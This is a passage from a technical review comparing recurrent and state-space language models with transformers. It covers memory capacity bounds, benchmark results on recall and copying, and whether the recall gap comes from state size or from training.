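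### State-space models, from S4 to Mamba-3

Mamba-2 came from a separate line of research that began with equations from control engineering. A state-space model updates its state by $h_t=Ah_{t-1}+Bx_t$ and reads it by $y_t=Ch_t$. In S4, an influential version from 2021, A, B and C are the same for every token, so the model can't selectively store a name and ignore a filler word. Mamba (2023) computes them partly from the current token. Later versions also simplified A, from a structured matrix of complex numbers in S4 to a list of real numbers in Mamba and a single number per head in Mamba-2. This last step turned the model into linear attention with decay, where B is the key, C is the query and x is the value.

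Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, argue that the simplifications went too far, and make three changes to Mamba-2:

- Each step writes a weighted mix of the current token and the one before it, rather than the current token alone.
- The state can rotate as well as shrink, which lets the model keep track of things that alternate, such as whether it has seen an odd or even number of ones.
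- An optional variant writes several key-value products per token into a state of the same size.

The third change uses computing power that would otherwise sit idle. During decoding, the chip spends most of its time moving the state in and out of memory. A Mamba layer performs about 2.5 operations per byte moved, while an NVIDIA H100 can do about 295 in the time it takes to move one byte. The variant does up to four times as much computation as Mamba-2 in about the same time.

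At 1.5 billion parameters, Mamba-3 scored an average of 0.6 percentage points higher than Gated DeltaNet across standard language tests, and the variant scored 1.8 points higher than Gated DeltaNet. The variant also predicted text as well as Mamba-2 while using a state half the size. This suggests better rules can let a model do more with a state of the same size, at least for general prediction.

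### Why a fixed state must fail at some length

Whatever its update rule, a recurrent model can repeat every text of a given length from memory only if its state is large enough. A text of n random tokens from a vocabulary of V tokens is one of Vⁿ possible texts, so identifying it takes n × log₂V bits. A state of b bits can take only 2ᵇ different values. If there are more texts than states, some texts lead to the same state, and the model must give the same answer for all of them.

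In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) prove this for every model with a fixed-size state, whatever its parameter count or update rule. If the state holds b bits, the probability of correctly copying a random text of n tokens from a vocabulary of size V is less than 2ᵇ/Vⁿ. Each missing bit halves this limit, so a state that is 10 bits too small copies fewer than one text in 1,000 correctly.

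In practice, this limit is high. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so even a state of 1,000 32-bit numbers could hold about 2,000 random tokens. A single recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid has a state of 552,960 numbers. With 16 bits per number and a vocabulary of 100,000, that state could in theory hold about 530,000 random tokens, and real text takes fewer bits because it is partly predictable. So the theorem doesn't explain why a recurrent model might lose a phone number after a few thousand tokens.

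The counting argument also applies to transformers, which avoid the limit only because their cache grows with the text. But a transformer needs few parameters to copy text, and Jelassi and colleagues construct one that does it with two layers. The first layer gives each position a code for the last n tokens. The second looks for an earlier position with the same code and outputs the token that followed it. This works as long as no sequence of n tokens occurs twice. For random text of L tokens, the probability of a repeat is below L²/Vⁿ, where V is the vocabulary size. With a vocabulary of 32,000, sequences of three tokens are enough to copy 10,000 tokens with an error probability of about three in a million.

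### Copying and lookup in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained models of about 160 million parameters to copy strings of up to 300 letters. The transformers needed about a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. Mamba still needed 100 times as much data when its state was large enough to hold the string, so limited room does not explain the gap. After training on strings of up to 50 tokens, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings got longer, while a transformer with a suitable position encoding copied strings of 1,000 tokens almost perfectly.

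The order of text and question also matters, because a recurrent model has to select what to keep as it reads, and this is much easier if it already has the question. In one task, the model read a string, then received a short sequence from it and had to output what came next in the string. Mamba did poorly on strings longer than those in its training. When the short sequence came first, Mamba handled longer strings perfectly, because it could look for that sequence and ignore everything else.

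For models trained on ordinary text, the study compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The Mamba models were slightly better at predicting text in general. They were much worse at three tasks that depend on the exact content of the context:

- In a phone book with at least 70 entries, the smallest Pythia model found the right number more often than the largest Mamba model.
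- The smallest Pythia model was also much better than the largest Mamba at repeating a passage word for word. When the words were in random order, the largest Mamba never copied 300 tokens correctly.
- On questions about short paragraphs, the two 2.8-billion-parameter models did about equally well, but Mamba got worse as the paragraphs grew longer and Pythia did not.

Three hundred random tokens would fit into about 150 32-bit numbers, a small fraction of Mamba's state, so the storage limit can't be the cause of the large gap the experiment found. The experiment also tested only the first version of Mamba, which has no delta rule.

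### Why more reasoning doesn't help, but another look does

A model that reasons step by step before answering can solve problems that it can't solve directly, so one might hope that this also makes up for a small state. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2025), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, prove that it doesn't. Step-by-step reasoning does make recurrent models more powerful, assuming a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory. But if the memory grows more slowly than the text, then for long enough texts no amount of reasoning lets a recurrent model do any of the following:

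- name the token at a given position
- name the token that followed a given token
- complete a short sequence that occurred in the text
- say whether a given token occurred more than a given number of times

A transformer of constant size can do all four, but a recurrent model can't. When the question comes after the text, the recurrent model has to answer from its final state, and further computation adds no information about the text. If it could name the token at every position, the whole text could be reconstructed from that state, which has too few bits for that.

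The proof covers counting, a holistic task, as well as lookup, but it depends on the question coming after the text. If the question came first, a recurrent model could count the specified token in a million-token text with a 20-bit counter.

Wen and colleagues also prove the result for deciding whether a network of points and lines is a tree (exactly one path connects any two points), which doesn't look like a retrieval problem. Suppose every point is connected to one of two hubs, and the last line listed joins two of the points. The network is a tree only if those two points have different hubs. The last line could join any two points, so the model has to remember every point's hub until the end.

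Either of two changes removes the limitation. The first is to let the model search its own context. The model writes a search pattern, and a program finds the matching place in the text and adds the result to the context. With this tool, a recurrent model of constant size can solve all of these problems, and in principle any problem that a computer can solve in polynomial time, if it reasons for long enough. The second is to add one attention layer after the recurrent layers, which has the same effect. These proofs show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them.

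Both changes give the model a memory that grows with the text, but they need very different amounts of storage. Storing the text as token IDs takes about 2 bytes per token, while an attention layer with 8 key-value heads of 128 dimensions each stores 4,096 bytes per token.

In experiments with very small models, Mamba with step-by-step reasoning got worse at the tree problem as the network grew from 16 to 64 points. Adding search made it almost perfect, and adding one attention layer made it as good as a transformer. Wen and colleagues also tested models of about 1.3 billion parameters on questions that require facts from two Wikipedia paragraphs. They used 350 questions that all the models could answer from those two paragraphs alone, then added up to six irrelevant paragraphs. When the paragraphs were in random order, the recurrent model's accuracy fell most, and a hybrid with only four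 attention layers did much better. When the two relevant paragraphs always came last, every model's accuracy stayed stable. So the extra length alone did no harm, but the recurrent model had trouble keeping the right facts while reading other material.

### How much a state holds in practice

Lindqvist and Orvieto measured capacity by training small models on multi-query associative recall. The model reads a list of random key-value pairs, then receives the keys again and must produce their values. A model with a state of 1,024 numbers recalled about 32 pairs. States of 256 and 4,096 numbers gave the same ratio of one pair per 32 numbers with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,768 tokens, the ratio was one pair per 36 numbers. Changing the number of parameters or heads made little difference if the state size stayed the same. The update rules also reached similar capacities,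 although models with decay took longer to learn the task.

Each recurrent layer in the same study's language models has a state of 131,072 numbers (8 heads of 128 × 128). The law predicts that such a layer can hold about 3,600 pairs. Lindqvist and Orvieto tested this by training single layers on 4,096 pairs in a context of 16K tokens. DeltaNet recalled 3,442 of them (84%), and plain linear attention recalled 3,018 (74%). At 2 bytes per number, the state takes 256 KiB. An attention layer with keys and values of the same size would need a 64 MiB cache for this context, 256 times as much.

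So a fixed state can store information very compactly, and a single layer can hold far more facts than most documents would require. However, these layers were trained only on recall, and Lindqvist and Orvieto found that ordinary language-model training leaves much of the capacity unused.

DeltaNet's result is still only 2.3% of the limit implied by the number of bits in its state. Each value in this task is one of about 16,000 tokens, so it takes 14 bits, and the key needs none because the question supplies it. At 16 bits per number, the state has 2.1 million bits, enough for about 150,000 pairs.

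Interference explains most of the difference. The layer reads its state with a single multiplication, so every stored pair adds a little noise to every answer. Koren and colleagues derive the probability of a correct answer for a simplified Mamba layer with a state of S numbers that stores N pairs:

$$p\approx\Phi\left(\sqrt{S/N}-\sqrt{2\ln V}\right)$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below z. The first term is the strength of the right answer relative to the noise, and the second is roughly the largest noise among the V tokens. For the test with 4,096 pairs and a vocabulary of 32,000, the formula gives Φ(5.66 − 4.55), or 86%. This is close to DeltaNet's 84%, although Koren and colleagues derived the formula for a single head and a single question. The trained layers thus perform about as well as this way of storing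 and reading pairs allows.

A better way of reading the state might recover some of the remaining bits, but the required state would still grow at the same rate. Koren and colleagues prove that any model with a fixed state needs a number of bits at least proportional to N × log V, so twice as many facts require about twice the state. Adding layers helps in the same way as enlarging the state, and in their experiments accuracy depended only on the number of layers multiplied by the state size.

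Lindqvist and Orvieto found nearly the same capacity for copying, about one token per 30 numbers. In this test, the rules for erasing made a larger difference. Single layers with a state of 131,072 numbers had to copy 4,096 random tokens:

| Design | Tokens copied correctly |
|---|---|
| Linear attention | 3,743 |
| DeltaNet | 3,701 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 3,605 |
| Gated linear attention, one decay factor per head | 3,428 |
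| Gated linear attention, one decay factor per row | 2,738 |
| Kimi Delta Attention | 1,988 |

The last two designs have a separate decay factor for each row, and training gave many of them poor values. In Kimi Delta Attention, 44% of the rows lost more than half their content with every token, so they stored almost nothing. Random tokens are an unusual test because every token matters equally and none should be forgotten, and each design was trained only once. Still, a layer can have a large state and use only part of it. In smaller models, the designs that use the delta rule (DeltaNet, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention) copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, the same pattern as in the two-key example. Plain linear attention was slightly more accurate on the first 16.

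If capacity depends on the size of the state, a larger state should hold more. Larger keys and values would enlarge it, but they normally need larger weight matrices to produce them. Sieberling and colleagues avoid most of this growth in parameters by giving each token a second, short key, which turns the state from a table into a stack of tables. With a second key of 16 dimensions, a small model stored about 16 times as many pairs with only 8% more parameters, not counting those for the vocabulary.

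The gain was smaller in language models. Quadrupling the state of a 400-million-parameter Gated DeltaNet raised its average score on six recall tasks from 26.2% to 31.1%, while a transformer of the same size scored 41.6%.

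## Did recurrent models underperform, and on which tasks?

Yang's remark about the "recent underperformance" of recurrent models refers to two reports, a benchmark paper from December 2023 and a comparison of small models from July 2024. Neither is strong evidence, because the first tested a hybrid model, and in the second the recurrent models did worse than transformers on short texts but better on longer ones. Other experiments from 2024 show more clearly that recurrent models did underperform, mainly when a text contained many similar items and the model had to pick out one or list several. They did about as well as transformers at finding a single planted sentence, and nearly as well at counting words.

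### The hybrid model in Marathon

*Marathon* (2023) introduced a test with 1,530 multiple-choice questions about texts of 2,000 to over 260,000 characters. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Of the ten open models compared, only StripedHyena-7B, which combines state-space layers with attention, was not an ordinary transformer. The table compares it with Mistral-7B, a transformer of the same size. In the two columns on the right, a search step first picked two passages of about 1,000 tokens each.

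| Accuracy (%) | StripedHyena | Mistral | StripedHyena with RAG | Mistral with RAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension and reasoning | 30.3 | 46.2 | 45.1 | 54.9 |
| Finding several pieces of information | 29.9 | 41.9 | 42.2 | 44.0 |
| Putting events in order | 25.0 | 28.9 | 30.9 | 32.2 |
| Calculation | 21.6 | 23.7 | 30.9 | 25.8 |
| Passage retrieval | 24.0 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 79.0 |
| Questions about one place in the text | 43.1 | 48.4 | 64.3 | 76.3 |
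| Average | 29.0 | 39.8 | 46.4 | 52.0 |

The largest gap is in passage retrieval, where the model has to find the paragraph that matches a description and StripedHyena did no better than guessing. Ordering and calculation come closest to holistic tasks, but without RAG both models scored near 25% on them. These tasks have only 152 and 97 questions, so chance typically moves a score by about four points, and the results can't show which design is better. GPT-4 scored 69% and 61%, so the questions were answerable but too hard for small models at the time.

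RAG raised StripedHyena's average by 17 points, or by 16 with a different retriever. Some transformers gained even more, so the benefit doesn't seem specific to StripedHyena's design. But its gap to Mistral shrank from 10.8 to 5.7 points, which suggests that about half of the gap came from the long inputs. RAG helped little with ordering and calculation, the two tasks closest to holistic ones. Across the ten open models, the average rose from 30.3% to 32.4% on ordering and fell from 27.1% to 26.6% on calculation. There were exceptions, such as Qwen-14B, which improved from 26% to 44% on ordering.

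StripedHyena was also handicapped by a smaller context window, 18K tokens against Mistral's 32K. The evaluators deleted the middle of any text that didn't fit, so with a text of 130,000 characters, roughly 32K tokens, Mistral could read nearly everything and StripedHyena little more than half. The smaller window probably doesn't explain StripedHyena's failure at passage retrieval, where the texts are much shorter. Bad formatting doesn't explain it either. StripedHyena used the requested answer format in only 38% of its replies, against 77% for Mistral, but with RAG it did so even less often and still scored far higher. Its attention layers could in principle have looked up the right passage, so the result is evidence about one early model more than about recurrence.

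### Within and beyond the training length

*How Well Can a Long Sequence Model Model Long Sequences?* (Huang, 2024) tested models with about 3 billion parameters on the 13 RULER tasks. Three of them, a Mamba-2 model, a transformer and a hybrid, had the same size and training data. Its results table also includes RWKV-6, a purely recurrent model from a separate project, and Sheared-LLaMA, a transformer.

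| Average RULER score (%) | Training length | 1K | 2K | 4K | 8K | 16K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-2 | 2K | 38.5 | 32.9 | 13.0 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Matched transformer | 2K | 46.6 | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Matched hybrid | 2K | 39.1 | 30.4 | 12.9 | 7.8 | 3.5 |
| RWKV-6 | 4K | 68.1 | 55.3 | 37.5 | 23.7 | 13.8 |
| Sheared-LLaMA | 4K | 84.4 | 69.9 | 58.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The transformers did better at the lengths they had seen in training, by 3.8 points in the matched pair at 2K tokens and by 21 points for Sheared-LLaMA over RWKV-6 at 4K. Both transformers dropped to about zero at twice the training length, while the recurrent models kept part of their score.

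These two results have different causes. Within the training length, all the models work under the conditions they were trained in, so the gap reflects how well they use the text. Beyond that length, the transformers fail because of how they encode position, which has little to do with memory. Attention on its own ignores the order of tokens, so most transformers mark each position with a code, and a model trained on 2K tokens has never seen the codes for later positions. A recurrent model reads tokens in order and needs no such code. Developers can fix this by training the transformer further on longer texts, which is now standard practice.

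The recurrent models led on longer texts but still missed many details. At 4K tokens, Mamba-2 scored zero on seven of the eight needle tasks. It earned most of its points by finding a needle in repeated filler sentences (a score of 60%), counting word frequencies (41%) and tracking variables through a chain of assignments such as X2 = X1 (35%). RWKV-6 did better, finding a single needle 81% of the time when Huang hid it in 8K tokens, twice the model's training length.

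RecurrentGemma-2B combines recurrent layers with local attention over about the last 2K tokens. In a 4K-token text, it found nearly every needle in the second half and none in the first 40%. Its perfect scores on shorter texts therefore seem to come from the attention layers, with the recurrent layers contributing little to retrieval.

The worst result for a recurrent model is also the least informative, because the model was tested on much longer texts than it was trained on. *∞BENCH* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RWKV-4, which was trained on texts of only 4K tokens, could find a five-digit pass key in texts of about 122K tokens. Its output was unintelligible and never contained the key, while the four other models found the key in 93% to 100% of cases. Zhang and colleagues stress that this is not evidence against the architecture, and they left RWKV-4 out of their other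 tasks.

Hsieh, Sun and colleagues (2024) also tested two recurrent models on their benchmark, *RULER*. RWKV-5 and a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters were far behind Llama 2 7B at lengths up to 4K tokens, and both got much worse at 8K. The Mamba model had less than half as many parameters as Llama 2 7B.

### The same size and the same data

Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) ran the most careful comparison in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They trained a Mamba-2 model, a transformer and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens in texts of 4K tokens. Mamba-2 averaged 54.7% on 12 standard tests with short inputs, slightly above the transformer's 53.2%, but scored 25 points lower than the transformer on RULER.

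The table groups the RULER tasks by type and adds Huang's matched pair. Each model's test texts were as long as its training texts.

| RULER score (%) | Mamba-2, 2.7B | Transformer, 2.7B | Mamba-2, 8B | Transformer, 8B | Hybrid, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One needle (3 tasks) | 64.5 | 42.0 | 93.7 | 91.8 | 98.6 |
| One needle among similar ones (3) | 9.3 | 42.4 | 19.8 | 83.8 | 93.7 |
| Several needles at once (2) | 32.9 | 33.0 | 42.1 | 95.8 | 97.8 |
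| Variable tracking (1) | 36.6 | 21.1 | 76.5 | 79.2 | 90.6 |
| Counting words (2) | 29.7 | 37.1 | 54.7 | 56.4 | 48.9 |
| Question answering (2) | 22.2 | 31.6 | 33.6 | 49.4 | 52.6 |
| All 13 tasks | 32.9 | 36.7 | 52.1 | 77.6 | 82.0 |

In the 8-billion-parameter pair, the five tasks with similar or multiple needles account for 90% of the gap. In the hardest of these, the whole text consists of needles, and Mamba-2 found the right one in 5.5% of cases. In the smaller pair, Mamba-2 would be ahead by five points without the three tasks that have similar needles. This fits the interference between overlapping keys described in the previous section. The smaller pair is weaker evidence, however, because its transformer doesn't show what attention can do. It found a needle in repeated filler only 25% of the time, while Sheared-LLaMA always did.

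The phone-book test from Jelassi and colleagues gave a similar result. The transformer was nearly perfect up to 4K tokens, but Mamba-2 became unreliable beyond about 1,000. In an earlier set of models, trained on 1.1 trillion tokens, the recurrent models' wrong answers often had several correct digits in the right places, which Waleffe and colleagues call "fuzzy memory". Giving the name before the phone book helped these models but didn't fix the problem, even within their training length. Jelassi and colleagues saw perfect results when the cue came first, but their models had been trained on that task.

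Only 4 of the hybrid's 56 layers are attention layers, but they were enough to remove the weakness on these synthetic tests. After further training on texts of 128K tokens, the hybrid handled phone books of more than 150K tokens perfectly. On nine more natural tasks, such as questions about articles and stories, the 4K hybrid matched the transformer at about 41%, and Mamba-2 reached 34%. When extended to 32K tokens, the hybrid fell slightly behind the extended transformer (44.2% against 45.6%), mostly on questions that combine several documents.

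### Recurrent models compared with a smaller cache

A developer can save memory by shrinking a transformer's key-value cache instead of switching to a recurrent model. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared both options in *KV Cache Compression, But What Must We Give in Return?*, using the first version of LongBench and a needle test. The table shows some of the results. H2O and StreamingLLM are methods that delete entries from the cache.

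| Score | One-document questions | Synthetic tasks | Summaries | Code completion | Needle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, full cache | 36.8 | 67.0 | 26.8 | 54.2 | 100.0 |
| Same, 1/8 of the cache (H2O) | 33.7 | 65.5 | 22.2 | 52.7 | 100.0 |
| Same, 1/8 of the cache (StreamingLLM) | 15.7 | 8.0 | 20.5 | 58.1 | 18.0 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 7.5 | 4.1 | 21.0 | 49.9 | 9.0 |
| RWKV-5 7B | 9.8 | 4.5 | 18.5 | 34.0 | 3.7 |
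| RecurrentGemma 9B | 24.5 | 9.0 | 21.9 | 60.8 | 26.7 |

H2O lost very little performance, unlike the recurrent models, but it has an advantage over them because it processes the whole prompt, including the question, with full attention before deleting the cache entries that received little attention. This saves memory during decoding but no computation during prefill. StreamingLLM deletes entries while it processes the prompt, keeping only the first few tokens and the most recent ones, and its retrieval scores collapsed. A recurrent model also has to discard information before it reaches the question. The difference between H2O and StreamingLLM suggests that this timing matters at least as much as the amount of memory.

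### How much else differed

The evidence against recurrent models is less uniform than the number of studies suggests, because most of the studies compared models that differed in several ways.

| Comparison | Differences besides the architecture | Where the recurrent or hybrid model was furthest behind |
|---|---|---|
| *Marathon* | Training data, context window | Passage retrieval |
| Huang, matched pair | None known | One needle among similar ones |
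| Huang, RWKV-6 and Sheared-LLaMA | Training data | Needle tasks |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nearly everything, including training length | Pass key, the only task |
| Hsieh and colleagues | Training data, and size for Mamba | Average of all tasks |
| Waleffe and colleagues | None of importance | One needle among similar ones |
| Yuan and colleagues | Training data and length, often also size and instruction tuning | Needle and synthetic tasks |

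Some of these other differences have large effects. Instruction tuning, the extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised RecurrentGemma-2B from 15.6% to 66.8% on one of Huang's question-answering tasks at 2K tokens. That gain is more than twice the gap Waleffe and colleagues found between Mamba-2 and a transformer on the same kind of task. The effect isn't reliable, though. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, a chat version of Mamba scored only 0.8 points higher on LongBench than the original.

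The amount of training matters too. After 1.1 trillion tokens, Waleffe and colleagues' Mamba-2 was 17 points behind the transformer on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with short questions. The gap almost vanished when the researchers hid the options and compared the probabilities of the full answers, so Mamba-2 had learned about as much but had trouble connecting an answer to its letter. After 3.5 trillion tokens, the gap on the normal exam was only 1.4 points. The phone-book problem remained after the same training, so slow learning of a test format can't explain it.

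Prompts can also favour one design. With small changes in wording, the hybrid's score on MuSiQue, a task with questions about several documents, ranged from 10.6% to 16.2%, while the transformer's ranged from 15.3% to 17.7%. Waleffe and colleagues point out that LongBench's prompts were written with transformers in mind.

### Did any of them test holistic understanding?

These studies barely test Yang's belief that recurrent models suit holistic tasks, and they give it little support. Word counting, which Hsieh and colleagues included in RULER as a stand-in for summarization, comes closest to a fair test. With equal size and data, Mamba-2 was 7 points behind the transformer at 2.7 billion parameters and 2 points behind at 8 billion. These gaps were much smaller than on retrieval tasks with similar needles. The prompt for one of the two counting tasks also begins with an instruction to keep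 track of word frequencies, which makes the task easier for a model with a fixed-size state.

In Huang's unmatched pair, RWKV-6 beat Sheared-LLaMA on that counting task at 4K tokens, 68% to 45%. But Sheared-LLaMA did better on the other counting task, and its instruction-tuned version scored 73% on the first, so RWKV-6's lead doesn't seem to come from its architecture.

The largest model with recurrent layers that Hsieh and colleagues tested was Jamba, a 52-billion-parameter hybrid of Mamba and full-attention layers. At 32K tokens, it scored 22 points lower than Mixtral 8x7B, a transformer of similar size, on needle tasks and 49 points lower on counting (38.5% against 87.8%). It scored higher only on question answering. If recurrence helped with holistic tasks, we would expect the gap to be smaller for counting than for retrieval. This is only a weak argument against Yang's view, because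 the two models' training data differed.

Yuan and colleagues' summary scores are only weak support for the belief, because they are poor evidence that a model took in the whole text. Mamba-2 reached 78% of Llama 3's score on summaries but only 20% on questions about one document. However, StreamingLLM reached 76% on summaries after throwing away seven eighths of the cache. LongBench grades summaries by how much their wording overlaps with a reference, so a model can get most of the points for plausible sentences on the right topic.

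Code completion has a similar problem, because Yang's method classed it as one of the most holistic tasks even though the nearby lines seem to matter most. Llama 3's score rose from 54.2 to 58.1 when StreamingLLM deleted most of the distant text.

### Results since 2025

Newer recurrent models still have trouble with very long texts. *xLSTM 7B* (2025) presents a purely recurrent model with 7 billion parameters. A version with additional training on texts of up to 32K tokens averaged 20% on long-context tasks at 131K tokens, which was competitive with state-space models and better than RWKV-5 and RWKV-6. Hsieh and colleagues measured 77% on RULER at 128K tokens for Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer trained for that length. The gap can't be attributed to recurrence alone, because the test tasks may differ and xLSTM was tested on texts four times as long as any in its training.

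The delta rule has not closed the gap either, at least in small models. In 2026 experiments by Sieberling and colleagues, Gated DeltaNet still did much worse on recall tasks than a transformer of the same size. Evidence from large models is harder to get because Qwen3.5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3-Flash are all hybrids, so we can't tell from their scores how well the recurrent layers would do alone.

An extra training stage with longer texts greatly improved xLSTM's long-context results without any change to the architecture, so at least some of the low scores of purely recurrent models in earlier comparisons may be due to their training.

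## Is the recall gap caused by limited memory or by training?

At the text lengths researchers have tested, training explains more of the gap than memory size does. A recurrent layer has room for thousands of facts, and extra training on recall improves recurrent models a lot without enlarging their memory. But transformers learn recall from ordinary text alone, so the recurrent architecture also contributes to the gap by making recall harder to learn.

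There are five candidate causes, and each predicts something different:

- The state is too small. If so, better training shouldn't help much.
- Decay favours recent text. If so, designs without decay should recall distant text well.
- Recurrent models learn recall slowly. If so, results should depend heavily on tuning and on the amount of training.
- Ordinary text gives a model little incentive to learn recall. If so, training that rewards recall more should help.
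- The model has to choose what to keep before it knows the question. If so, it should help to put the question first or to show the text twice.

### Where the gap appears

Lindqvist and Orvieto trained five language models with about 340 million parameters each on 15 billion tokens of educational web text, with a context of 4,096 tokens. One used full attention and four used different recurrent layers, with the rest of the design unchanged. They then compared the models' prediction loss on new text. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct next token. A loss 0.1 nats higher means about 10% less probability for the correct token.

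One study looked separately at tokens that a model could predict by recall. Suppose a text mentions "Professor Okafor", and the word "Professor" appears again 600 tokens later. If the pair is rare in the training data, the model probably hasn't memorised it, but it can look up what followed "Professor" the first time.

| Loss compared with full attention (nats) | Share of tokens | DeltaNet | Gated linear attention | Gated DeltaNet | Kimi Delta Attention |
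|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rare pairs | 1.7% | +0.18 | +0.22 | +0.14 | +0.12 |
| Of these, repeated within 511 tokens | 1.4% | +0.12 | +0.15 | +0.09 | +0.07 |
| Of these, repeated after 512 or more | 0.3% | +0.46 | +0.56 | +0.39 | +0.33 |
| All other tokens | 98.3% | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | −0.02 |

The recurrent models predict ordinary tokens about as well as the transformer. The gap per token is much larger on tokens that require recall, especially over long distances. A gap of 0.46 nats means DeltaNet gives the correct token 37% less probability. But these tokens are so rare that the recall gap adds only 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the average loss. Training minimises that average, so it puts very little pressure on a model to get better at recall.

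The table is also evidence against decay as the main cause. DeltaNet has no decay, yet its long-distance gap is larger than those of Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention, which both use decay.

### Ordinary questions can hide the gap

The gap depends on how closely the cue, here the preceding word, matches the original text. When a rare word returned after at least 512 tokens and the word before it was the same as the first time, the recurrent models were 0.52 to 0.85 nats worse than attention. When the word before it was different, they were only 0.02 to 0.20 nats worse.

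Lindqvist and Orvieto checked whether this also affects question answering. In the usual test, the model reads a document and then completes a sentence, such as one about who played the Goblin King in the film *Labyrinth*. In the prefix-prompt test, the model instead gets the four words just before the answer in the document, here "Goblin King (played by". To rule out answers the model had learned in training, the researchers also replaced the answer throughout the document with random words, so that "David Bowie" became "Syrup Check". The table shows how often the model gave the replacement.

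| Dataset | Average length (tokens) | Attention, usual prompt | Attention, exact words | Kimi Delta Attention, usual prompt | Kimi Delta Attention, exact words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 309 | 7.0% | 54.1% | 6.6% | 38.8% |
| TriviaQA | 346 | 16.4% | 73.8% | 14.4% | 60.3% |
| SWDE | 1,302 | 37.0% | 59.0% | 11.2% | 25.3% |
| Natural Questions | 1,832 | 9.0% | 40.1% | 2.7% | 12.1% |
| FDA | 2,271 | 52.0% | 71.2% | 5.7% | 6.7% |

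With the usual prompt, the two models perform almost equally on the short texts, mainly because both are bad at using the document. The exact words help both models, but they help the attention model more. The recurrent model also falls further behind as the documents get longer. With the exact words, it gives 72% to 82% as many correct answers as the attention model on the two short datasets, 43% on SWDE, 30% on Natural Questions and 9% on FDA. The datasets differ in other ways besides length, but a benchmark of questions about short passages will probably understate the gap.

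### The state has room that ordinary training leaves unused

Single layers trained only on recall can hold thousands of pairs, as described earlier. Lindqvist and Orvieto also tested recall in complete language models, by repeating a passage and measuring the share of tokens in the second copy that each model predicted correctly. After ordinary training, the transformer scored 95.4% with a passage of 2,048 tokens and DeltaNet scored 56%. With 4,096 tokens, DeltaNet fell to about 50%, which is what it scored without having seen the passage before.

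After extra training on copying, the same DeltaNet model got 99.8% right at 4,096 tokens. With more training on longer passages, it reached 98% at 16,384 tokens. Its state stayed the same size throughout, so a state that was too small can't have caused the original failure. But the model had become specialized in copying, and its accuracy on passages it had not seen before fell from 49.4% to 22.4%.

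A useful model needs a gentler intervention, and Lindqvist and Orvieto tried two during the last fifth of training. The first copies short passages to a later place in the same text, with a target of 10% copied tokens. This raises the share of repeated rare pairs from 1.7% to 2.9%. The second gives more weight to tokens that the model predicts much better from the full context than from a window of at most 512 tokens. If the full context makes the correct token more than 2.7 times as probable, the token's weight is multiplied by that ratio, up to a maximum of five. For example, a token whose probability rises from 10% to 30% counts three times as much.

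Together, the two changes raised the recurrent models' average accuracy at extracting facts from documents by 18.5 percentage points, to about 34%, and their accuracy on questions by 5.2 points, with the same total number of training tokens. However, the models became slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. Their average perplexity on two standard tests, which is roughly the number of words the model is choosing between, rose by 2.0 from about 30.

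After this training, all four recurrent models did slightly better than the ordinarily trained transformer on rare pairs repeated after 512 or more tokens, by 0.03 to 0.15 nats, so by that comparison the long-distance gap closed. But the same training improved the transformer by 0.37 nats, which put it 0.22 to 0.34 nats ahead again, about two thirds of the original gap. Too little incentive therefore explains perhaps a third of the gap, and the rest has to do with how well each architecture learns from the same incentive.

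Kimi Delta Attention improved more when both changes were applied throughout training. Its accuracy at extracting facts rose to 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of the transformer with ordinary training, and its perplexity rose no more than before. The transformer, however, reached 65% with both changes in only the last fifth of training. The gains were also unreliable. On one needle task, the recurrent model trained with both changes throughout scored 99% at 2K tokens, 40% at 4K and 97% at 8K. On the tasks with the most similar needles, the recurrent models gave almost no correct answers, while attention scored up to 99% on one of them.

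### Recall is harder for a recurrent model to learn

*Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) reports over 3,000 training experiments with small models that had to recall pairs or copy strings. The experiments varied the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the model. Transformers learned the tasks at a wide range of rates. Mamba and Hyena, an efficient design based on long convolutions, had near-zero accuracy at most rates but were almost perfect within a narrow range. An influential earlier comparison tried only a few rates, so it could have missed this range. With a better rate, Mamba solved recall tasks that had seemed too long for it.

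The model's shape also affects how well it copies. A Mamba model with 150 million parameters in 24 narrow layers copied 16% of the test strings correctly. Another with the same number of parameters in 12 wider layers copied all of them, like the transformer. The 24-layer model had about 45% more total state, because with Mamba's usual settings the state grows with the number of layers times their width. It evidently had enough memory but didn't learn to use it. Some of Mamba's poor results in earlier copying experiments may therefore come from tuning and shape.

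DeltaNet was as easy to train as a transformer in these experiments. Okpekpe and Orvieto suspect that decay makes recurrent models harder to train, because it weakens the training signal as well as the memory. With a decay factor of 0.99 per token, only 0.7% of the signal reaches a token 500 places earlier, so the model hardly learns to retain that token. This is plausible, but the experiments used only synthetic tasks. In the 340-million-parameter language models, DeltaNet's stability did not give it better recall than Gated DeltaNet or Kimi Delta Attention, which add decay to the delta rule.

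### A few heads do most of the retrieval

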